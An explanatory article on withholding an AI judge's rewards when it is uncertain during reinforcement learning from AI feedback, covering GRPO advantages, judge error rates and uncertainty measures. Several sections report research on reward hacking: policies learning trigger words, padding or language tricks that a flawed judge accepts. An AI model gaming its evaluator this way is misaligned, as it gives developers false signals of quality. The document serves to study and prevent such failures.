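# Withholding rewards when an AI judge is uncertain: methods, trade-offs and evidence

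## How an AI judge's reward trains a policy, and what withholding it means

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model, the judge, scores the behaviour of another model in training. Withholding rewards under uncertainty means that the training procedure ignores a score when the judge is unsure of it. This is meant to reduce how many of the judge's wrong guesses affect training.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, the score is the *reward*, and one complete attempt is a *rollout*. A rollout might be one episode of play in a video game or, for a language model, one response to a prompt. A language model could give many responses to the same prompt, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay,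 Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats the policy as a probability distribution over responses, which training reshapes.

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, there is often no such program, and paying people to compare outputs is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the judge instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two versions. In one, the language model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and a separate reward model learns from those predictions. In the other, the language model supplies the reward directly. The judge may also use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*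 (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as the weighted sum of the judge's scores on each criterion.

The term *AI judge* covers all of these, as well as a model that compares images or positions in a game. In each case, a model's judgment substitutes for what the designers care about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with an AI's estimate of it, so bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort the training objective.

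### From a reward to an update

Training methods compare each reward with a baseline, because one more success on a prompt the policy already gets right every time is no reason to change the policy. The difference, usually rescaled, is the *advantage*. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no second network because it samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

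One round of GRPO has four steps, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) set them out in *Rate or Fate?*, a mathematical study of training on faulty rewards. The policy produces $G$ responses to a prompt. The judge gives each one a reward $r_i$. The procedure then turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero. Last comes the update itself, which in its simplest form is

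$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative, so above-average responses become more likely and below-average ones less likely. Full GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

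If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. In DeepSeekMath's basic version, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so when a judge approves a wrong answer, the update also reinforces the faulty reasoning that led to it.

### A group of four, with and without errors

Suppose the policy answers an arithmetic problem four times. Responses A and B are right, and C and D are wrong. The judge gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to each one it rejects.

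| Judge's verdicts | Rewards (A, B, C, D) | Mean | Std | Advantages (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Wrongly accepts C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Wrongly rejects B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Both errors | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |

(The convention for the standard deviation varies, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root would turn the first row into ±0.87. The signs stay the same.)

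In the second row, one flipped verdict raises C from −1 to +0.58, so training now reinforces C's mistake as strongly as the correct answers. The error also affects the other three responses, because they share a baseline with C. A and B lose part of their credit, and D, which is no worse than C, is the only response penalized. The third row shows the opposite error, where a correct response is penalized along with the two wrong ones.

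Accepting C is a *false positive* and rejecting B is a *false negative*. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. One number combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. A perfect judge has $J = 1$, a judge no better than chance has $J = 0$, and a judge with negative $J$ favours wrong answers over right ones. Rad and colleagues show that in GRPO the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The values in the table match this formula. With no errors the gap is 2. With either error alone, $J$ is 0.5 and the gap shrinks to about 1.15, so right answers are still favoured on average even though one of the four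 responses gets an advantage with the wrong sign. With both errors, $J$ is 0 and the gap disappears.

Actual judges have a $J$ well below 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward-givers, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. That gives a $J$ of about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90. But most tasks that call for an AI judge have no rule-based checker.

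An average $J$ of 0.50 can also hide large differences between prompts. If the mix of right and wrong answers is similar throughout, the judge could have a $J$ of 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. If developers could tell the halves apart during training, they could use the more reliable verdicts and ignore the rest.

### Withholding and the reject option

In *always-on feedback*, every verdict becomes a reward, however unsure the judge is. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead to "issue uninformative rewards for states in which the LLM is uncertain". Their earlier workshop paper, *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), makes the same proposal. Their judge compares situations in simple games and simulated robot control, and the reward shrinks towards zero the more the judge's answers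 disagree when a question is repeated.

*Withholding* is any scheme that makes the judge's signal uninformative where the judge is uncertain. A designer can set the reward to zero, cancel the rollout's effect on the update, or drop the rollout. These operations differ because a reward of zero falls below the mean in any GRPO group with a success, and so acts as a penalty.

The underlying idea is much older than language models. In pattern recognition, a classifier with a *reject option* may decline to classify an input it would probably get wrong. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting and worked out how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds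 20%.

In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide a system that can decline to answer into a predictor, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to let the answer through. They give two grounds for rejection. The input may lie in a region where the predictor cannot separate the classes, or it may be unlike anything in the predictor's training data. An AI judge can face both problems, because some responses are borderline and a policy that keeps changing may start to produce kinds of responses the judge has rarely seen.

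The analogy is limited because a judge's mistakes affect the answers it later has to score. If it approves a wrong answer, the policy becomes more likely to produce similar ones, whereas a classifier that misreads one scan doesn't affect the next. This makes the harm from a mistake harder to estimate in training than in classification. The harm from a rejection is also harder to estimate, because it depends on what the policy would have learned from the discarded verdict.

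*Coverage*, a term from the same literature, is the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer. For a judge in training, it is the share of rollouts or comparisons on which the procedure uses the judge's signal, so always-on feedback has a coverage of 100%. Error rates can be very misleading when reported without coverage. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it leaves 95% of questions unanswered. The second model might do just as well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Similarly, a judge that withholds nearly all its feedback could have an equally low error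 rate while the policy learns almost nothing.

### Abstaining policies and rare rewards

An abstaining judge is different from an abstaining policy. Many researchers use rewards to train language models to answer "I don't know" when they would otherwise make something up. TruthRL, a method that Zhang and colleagues test, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a similar scheme on grade-school mathematics problems, with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If a policy has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward for answering is $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

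Trained policies follow that arithmetic only loosely. When the penalty was a quarter of a critical value, the models from two training runs abstained on 1% and 3% of test problems, compared with 2% before training. When the penalty was 25% above the critical value, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had previously solved in five or fewer of eight attempts, and on 1% of the others.

In these schemes, the zero is a reward for something the policy did, and it can strongly reinforce that behavior. If a group contains one "I don't know" and three wrong answers, the GRPO formula with TruthRL's rewards gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73, which trains the policy to abstain more often. When a judge abstains, by contrast, the policy has answered as usual and the judge cannot tell whether the answer is good. The aim is then to make that response neither more nor less likely. Withholding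 concerns only the judge's uncertainty, so rewards for "I don't know" are a separate subject.

Rare rewards can also be confused with withheld ones, because both can fill a log with zeros. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only output that contained the whole string. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Every zero in these runs correctly recorded a failure to produce the quotation, whereas a response whose reward is withheld may have been excellent. The smaller model almost never produced a success to reinforce, and rewards for partial progress are a natural remedy for that problem.

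The two problems can still occur together. If a judge is least certain about the hardest prompts, where the policy rarely succeeds, withholding rewards may remove the successes most useful for training the policy.

### Fewer wrong lessons, or fewer lessons

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 rollouts. It is confident about 700 of them and right on 95% of those, and it is unsure about the other 300 and right on 60%. If every verdict is used, 155 of them (15.5%) are wrong. Withholding the unsure verdicts cuts coverage to 70% and leaves 35 wrong verdicts (5% of those used), but it also discards 180 correct ones. If the judge errs equally often on right and wrong responses, its $J$ on the unsure portion is 0.2, which is a weak signal but still points the right way on average.

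Whether to discard it depends on the pattern of the 120 errors. If they are scattered at random, they largely cancel out over many updates, and withholding may only slow the policy's learning, since training still has to generate and judge all 1,000 rollouts. If they share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as a confident opening phrase, they are *exploitable errors*, and 120 today could become several hundred after further training. With random errors, withholding mainly affects *sample efficiency*, meaning how much experience or how many updates the policy needs to reach a given level. Exploitable errors affect how good the final policy can get, so avoiding them could justify losing the 180 correct verdicts.

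## Deciding whether withholding can help: which judge errors do harm

Withholding rewards helps only if it removes verdicts that would have done harm. Some wrong verdicts do far more harm than others, depending mainly on whether the policy can influence when the judge makes mistakes.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A *random error* depends only on whether the response is right. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers by chance, the policy cannot raise that rate by changing how it writes. A *systematic error* depends on some property of the prompt or the response, such as a topic, a format or a keyword. Exploitable errors are systematic, but Gupta and Joshi point out that there are other systematic errors the policy cannot exploit. For example, a wrong answer key for one mathematics problem misleads the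 judge on that problem only, and the policy does not choose its problems.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. A wrong response earns an average reward of $\rho^+$ and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. One equation covers both:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

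GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. The constant $\rho^+$ is part of every response's expected reward, so the subtraction removes it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - \bar r] = J\,(r_i^* - \bar r^*)$$

On average, then, a judge with random errors updates the policy in the same direction as a perfect judge, but the update is $J$ times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size again, but not the direction.

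Rad and colleagues use this to work out how $p$, the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer, changes during training. In the simplest case,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

All the other factors are positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of $J$ affects only how fast this happens. By the paper's estimate, training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge and reaches the same result.

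That result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. With this penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a judge with a lower $J$ leaves the policy making more mistakes, however long training runs.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped those verdicts at fixed rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

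| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, and a $J$ only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

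At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation $\sigma$ may explain part of this. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. These values are for large groups; in groups of eight, as in the experiment, the difference is smaller but in the same direction. At 90% accuracy, $J/\sigma is instead higher with only false positives, which fits a result from Egashira and colleagues. Their OLMo3-7B model reached 93.5% on arithmetic with a perfect judge, 87.4% when the judge accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 80.0% when it rejected half of all right ones.

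But the formula cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks after clean training. Adding 10% false positives lowered that average by 1.6 points, and adding 10% false negatives lowered it by 0.6, although the formula predicts nearly equal drops at about that accuracy.

### How much random error a policy can tolerate

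The best-known evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization and flipped the rewards of all four rollouts for a random share of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, which gives a $J$ of 0.2, the model peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero at only 30% flips, even though $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

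Reaching 72% with 40% of rewards flipped is weak evidence of how much the Qwen model learned from the remaining signal, because it can score nearly as well with no information about correctness. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked its answers. It still peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, against 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

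How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems. When they inverted the rewards of whole groups at random, the average late score stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Flipping the rewards of individual responses did more damage. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 for clean training, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

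Flipping every reward in a group exactly reverses the group's advantages. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $1-2q$ times the clean one, which is $J$ again. Individual flips also create advantages where there should be none. If all eight responses in a group are right, a whole-group flip gives them all a reward of 0, so their advantages stay at zero. If the judge wrongly rejects just one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Lv and colleagues, however, had assumed that flipping individual rewards would hardly matter.

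Random errors can therefore lower final quality as well as slow training, particularly on a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data, a penalty for drifting from the reference model and no clipping of large updates, so its setup may account for some of the drop.

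Lv and colleagues also ran a test closer to everyday use of an AI judge. They trained reward models that picked the more helpful of two answers with 85%, 75% or 65% accuracy, then used each one to train a policy on open-ended questions. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4 percentage points and the one from the 65% model by about 25. The least accurate model also gave scores bunched around the middle of its scale, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

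### Systematic errors outside the policy's reach

When an answer key is wrong, the judge rejects every right answer to that problem and accepts a particular wrong one. Its false-negative rate on that problem is 100%, so its $J$ is zero or negative. If the policy never produces the wrong answer in the key, every response earns 0 and the problem doesn't change the policy. If the policy sometimes produces that answer, training reinforces it each time the problem comes up. Wrong keys should therefore do the most harm when they match mistakes the policy already makes.

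Zhu and Kang tested this case by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. According to a summary of the work from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), earlier reports of robustness to "100% incorrect" data had used data in which a significant portion of the labels were right.

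Other errors of this kind do almost no harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete unit tests raised training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. Even over 800 steps, the policy did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests.

Judge errors vary in how easily a policy can exploit them. Egashira and colleagues built a judge that accepted any response whose length fell within a set range. In most settings, this was hard for the policy to exploit and only slowed training. But when the range was around 300, close to the length that responses reach in normal training, the policy produced responses in that range more often and learned less arithmetic.

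Policies can often learn despite systematic false negatives. When the judge rejected every correct answer containing a common mathematical formatting mark, Qwen3-1.7B still reached 85.2%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect judge. When the judge rejected everything in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B stayed in English but inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models learned the arithmetic after a delay. If the judge rejects every answer in a subject area, however, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing in that area.

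### Errors the policy can exploit

Egashira and colleagues' main experiment tested what happens when the policy can trigger an error at will. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could plant chosen errors in an otherwise perfect judge and track the true accuracy. They trained each model for 500 steps and tested it on 500 new questions.

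| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two keywords did such different damage because models answered differently when using each one. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the calculation more or less normally. Once nearly every response contained it, all the rewards were equal, so learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up result. Training then favoured wrong answers with code over right answers without it, until the models could no longer do the task.

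To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage a perfect judge would give to responses containing the trigger. They trained a model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Training plateaued when a common phrase had a positive value and collapsed when it had a negative one, while rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, and the model trained on it ended at 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had almost the same value, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and its model reached 89%.

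The judge's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, a judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more damage.

When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost normal. In the other half of cases, the judge correctly rejected the wrong answers, so training penalised them. A withheld verdict carries no penalty, so this result does not show that partial withholding would work. If half of the triggered responses are rewarded and training ignores the rest, training still favours the trigger, and the policy would probably learn it more slowly instead of dropping it.

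These errors were planted, but policies also exploit flaws in real AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite one run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept. With another judge, training on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into empty answers. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded against rubrics, policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. The survey concludes that the structure of a judge's errors determines the kind of outcome, and the error rate determines how much harm occurs within that kind.

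*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the judge accepts some wrong answers, helps explain why exploitation can accelerate. The growth of wrong answers among accepted ones depends on two terms. The first measures whether learning to give right answers also makes the accepted wrong ones more likely, and it can be negative. The second is never negative, and it increases with the share of accepted answers that are already wrong. Exploitation can therefore speed itself up, although a sufficiently negative first term can reverse it.

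### An illustration: when weak verdicts are worth keeping

The following numbers are made up for illustration. A judge is 95% accurate on 60% of cases and 55% accurate on the other 40%, and it can tell which cases are which. Count each right verdict as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The average is then 0.90 on the strong cases and 0.10 on the weak ones. Always-on feedback has a mean signal of

$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.58$$

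Withholding replaces the weak verdicts with zeros, which lowers the mean slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54, but also removes a lot of noise. Dividing the squared mean by the second moment (the average of the squared values) accounts for both effects. In a simple model of training, this ratio is proportional to the progress per update when each scheme uses its best step size. The ratio is $0.58^2/1 = 0.34$ for always-on feedback and $0.54^2/0.6 = 0.49$ for withholding.

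The result depends heavily on how weak the weak cases are:

| Accuracy on the weak cases | Always-on feedback | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.49 |

More generally, suppose the mean signal is $a$ on the share $c$ of cases that the procedure keeps, and $b$ on the rest. Withholding comes out ahead when

$$b < \frac{a\sqrt{c}}{1+\sqrt{c}}$$

In this example the limit is 0.39, or an accuracy just under 70%. The right-hand side is never more than half of $a$, so by this measure, discarding verdicts that carry more than half the signal of the others always does more harm than good.

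The gain also requires a larger step size. The best step is proportional to the mean divided by the second moment. This ratio is 0.58 for always-on feedback and 0.90 for withholding, so the best step is about 55% larger with withholding. A team that turns on withholding without increasing the step size could see somewhat slower progress, although an optimiser that rescales its own steps may make up part of the difference.

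The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that all cases are equally valuable for learning, but neither assumption is safe in practice. Rad and colleagues' equations imply that a policy learns fastest from prompts it gets right about half the time, and a judge may well be unsure about many of those. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The ratio overstates the benefit of withholding if the uncertain verdicts fall on the most useful prompts. It understates the benefit if those verdicts share an error the policy can exploit.

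### A test before training

Withholding rewards to avoid random errors mostly replaces one slowdown with another, so a large gain is likely only if the judge tends to be uncertain when it makes errors the policy can exploit. Developers can check for this before training by collecting a sample of the policy's own responses with trustworthy labels and sorting them by how uncertain the judge is.

The first step is to estimate $J$ among the uncertain verdicts. If $J$ is negative, those verdicts push the policy in the wrong direction, and withholding them should help even without a risk of exploitation. If it is close to zero, withholding them loses little. If it is more than about half of the $J$ among the confident verdicts, withholding will probably slow training, and only the risk of exploitation would justify it.

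The next step is to look for a feature shared by the wrong responses that the judge accepts, such as a stock opening or unusual length. A feature that the policy already produces fairly often is more dangerous than a rare one, and its conditional advantage gives some idea of whether to expect a plateau or a collapse. This step should also check whether the judge is uncertain when the feature appears, because withholding will not stop the policy from learning to produce wrong responses that the judge confidently accepts. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, no analysis of the judge's verdicts alone is guaranteed to identify which accepted answers are wrong, so this step depends on the trustworthy labels.

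Developers can also write test responses that include likely tricks. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, for a task in which a model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which features of the request mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. They measured how often each of several flawed judges preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average.

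One judge checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, and ignored irrelevant extras. It preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge with heavy random noise, but only the first judge overrated padded explanations. The policy trained with it learned to pad, in one case citing eight features where three settled the decision. The judge's reported score reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on exact rewards raised true quality to an average of 0.871. Random noise weakened learning but did not teach the policy to exploit the judge, and a language-model judge did no harm because its errors did not change the ranking of explanations.

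In repeat runs with other models and settings, the audit still predicted the kind of failure, but the amount of damage varied too much to forecast. A test like this can therefore warn of exploitation without showing how much withholding rewards would protect final quality. Its results may also go out of date as the policy's responses change during training.

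## Measuring when the judge is uncertain

To sort verdicts by uncertainty, developers need to measure how unsure the judge is. They can do this by repeating a question, changing the order of its options, asking other judges, reading the judge's internal probabilities or letting it answer "unsure". None of these methods shows directly whether a verdict is right. A measure is useful for withholding rewards only if the verdicts it flags are wrong more often than the rest.

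A judge may be unsure because a response is borderline or because it is unfamiliar. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from noise in the data and *epistemic* when it comes from what the model doesn't know. A judge comparing two equally good essays has aleatoric uncertainty, and withholding its verdict loses little because there is no difference in quality to teach. If an essay is in a language the judge has barely seen, the uncertainty is epistemic, and the verdict may be consistently wrong in one direction.

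### Repeating the query

The simplest way to measure a judge's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, as Lin and colleagues did. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. If 43 of 50 answers favour the same response, the flip rate is 14%.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 comparisons on each of 29 pairs of good responses, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but a minority of pairs accounted for most of the flips. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of pairs had flip rates above 20%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so some of the flips may reflect order rather than chance.

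This method requires extra calls to the judge. On average, it took 11 answers for the majority to match the 50-answer verdict 95% of the time. Fewer calls can flag some unstable verdicts, but they miss many. A judge that gives its less common answer 30% of the time will give three identical answers in a row 37% of the time, and five in a row 17%.

The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 and as little as 70% of the time at 1. A cut-off chosen at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another.

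Repeating a comparison cannot reveal a bias that is the same every time. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and the most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favored each position half the time, but Qwen favored one position in about 69% of its comparisons.

### Swapping the order of two options

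In a swap test, the judge compares the same two responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same response both times, the verdict is kept. If its choice changes with the order, the pair can be left out of training. The test doubles the number of judge calls, and it works only for comparisons, not for ratings of single responses.

The loss of coverage can be large. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of similar length. When they had to pick a winner, their verdicts flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. They mostly favoured the summary placed next to the original article in the prompt. *WARP* (2026) counted inconsistent pairs as ties and found tie rates of 46% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek v3.2. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge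 for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), however, reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges it tested. The task seems to matter as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small position bias on the general chat questions that Norman and colleagues used. But on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which the order affected Haiku's answers. Haiku chose the second position in both orders for 794 of them, and the first position in both orders for one.

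Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, describe VLM-PBRS, a method that turns a vision model's comparisons of images into extra rewards. They took 100 images from each of four simulated robot-control tasks and had Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter model, judge which of two images was closer to the goal. They tested every combination in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons per task.

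| Task | Chose first image | Chose second image | "No preference" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open a window | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open a drawer | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open a door | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |

Always choosing the second image would score 49.5%. The model chose the second image at least 80% of the time on every task, so repeating a query in one order would probably make its answers look confident. A swap test, which queries each pair in both orders, exposes this bias. When the model picks the same image in both orders, it votes once for the first position and once for the second. The window task had 639 votes for the first position, so at most 639 of its 4,950 pairs can be consistent, and the test would discard at least 87% of the pairs.

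The counts also put bounds on how accurate the remaining pairs can be. If the model picks the same position twice, exactly one of its two answers is right. If every pair were like this, there would be 4,950 right answers, so any surplus must come from consistent pairs. The window task has a surplus of about 520, which is possible only if at least 90% of its consistent pairs were right, so the swap test would keep a small but highly accurate set of verdicts. The drawer task has a shortfall. Even allowing for the "no preference" answers, fewer than 40% of its consistent pairs could have been right, so the verdicts the test kept would be less accurate than coin flips.

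Swapping the order also misses any bias based on a feature of the response itself, such as length, because that feature is the same in either position. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the summaries' lengths, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons.

The test can also discard useful knowledge. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked judges to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Some judges chose correctly in only one order, but most of those correct choices were not lucky guesses. The more capable models identified the flaw when explaining them more than 86% of the time.

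### The spread of probabilities over ratings

A language model that rates a response from 1 to 5 first assigns a probability to each possible rating. Developers with access to these probabilities can measure how widely they are spread across the ratings without calling the model again.

Suppose one judge gives a rating of 3 with certainty, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. Both have a mean rating of 3, so a training procedure that uses only the mean would treat them alike. Their variances are

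$$1 \times (3-3)^2 = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times (1-3)^2 + 0.5 \times (5-3)^2 = 4$$

On a 1-to-5 scale, an even split between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4, the largest possible. A withholding rule based on variance would use a rating of 3 when the judge is certain of it, but would discard the split verdict. Entropy, another common measure of spread, doesn't depend on the distance between ratings. An even split between 3 and 4 therefore has the same entropy as an even split between 1 and 5, although its variance is only 0.25.

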